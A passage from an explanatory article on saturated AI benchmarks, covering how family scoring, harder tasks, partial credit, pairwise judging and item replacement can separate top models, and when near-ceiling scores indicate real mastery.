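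The wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily make the ranking more certain either. If errors are independent, two models that score 96% and 98% on single questions would score about 85% and 92% on families, so the gap grows from 2 points to 7. But with only 136 families, the standard error of the gap also grows, from about 1.0 to 3.8 points, so the gap is about 1.9 standard errors in both cases. Family scores add information when models distribute their errors differently. If one model makes all its mistakes in a few families and another makes the same number across many, the first is easier to rely on because its users can learn which tasks to avoid.

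Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Because the questions were selected this way, the models are probably more reliable on everyday simple questions than these scores suggest.

### Choosing a remedy

When the leading models' scores are bunched together, testers can often find out why from existing results by counting the items that one leading model passes and another fails. If there are hardly any, adding more items of the same kind won't help much. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a set of 57 programming tasks that required changing only one to five lines of code. Models passed 91% to 95% of them, and at most three tasks separated any pair of models. Even if the same model passed every task that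 separated a pair, a significant result would require six such tasks, so the set would have to be at least twice as large. In practice, the weaker model also passes some tasks that the stronger one fails, so the set would have to be larger still, and harder tasks are the better remedy.

Adding items, or attempts at each item, makes sense when models often solve different items but get similar total scores, as on SWE-bench Verified. Better grading tests also help here, because unreliable grading adds noise to every comparison.

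Finer scoring can take less work than either remedy, since testers can sometimes apply it to existing results. It can also separate models with very low scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives partial credit for programming tasks according to how many of their requirements a solution meets. Four models that had earned full credit in 1% to 4% of their attempts scored between 32% and 40% with partial credit, and one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly ahead of the others. To limit the credit for a solution that misses the main requirement, the task's author can mark some requirements as essential and cap the score at, for example, 60% if a solution misses one of them.

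*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a judge to compare two models' solutions side by side on questions that nearly every model answers correctly. A clearer or more complete solution can count for more than another correct one. These comparisons predicted the models' ability on unsaturated questions better than the baseline method did, but the advantage shrank as the researchers restricted the test to questions that more models had solved. The method may therefore help least on the easiest questions, where testers most need another source of information.

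Replacing old items with new ones guards against leaks, but it doesn't help separate the best models if the new items are no harder. LiveBench replaces its items and still had one of the highest indexes in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. Replacing items works best when the difficulty also rises as models improve, which is the aim of HLE-Rolling, the rolling version of Humanity's Last Exam.

A benchmark's makers can replace it and still compare new models with older ones if they run a few of the older models on the new one. Dong and colleagues tested this by splitting ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half. Rerunning three reference agents linked the two scales almost as accurately as rerunning every old model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points.

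### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself. If a benchmark is sound and the best models all score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task, in which case there is no need to rank them on it.

A high score alone doesn't establish this. The models should also do equally well on new questions of the same kind, as the strongest models did on the GSM1k school mathematics problems. Someone should also check the remaining failures. A model that scores 95% may be failing only on questions with wrong answer keys, or it may have a real weakness that the questions it answers correctly don't test. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about AI's abilities has been settled.

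The score a model needs depends on its use. A model that reads 97% of signs correctly may be good enough to caption holiday photographs, but it would misread about 30 of every thousand road signs. Developers can still use a benchmark that every good model passes to check that a new model hasn't lost an old skill.
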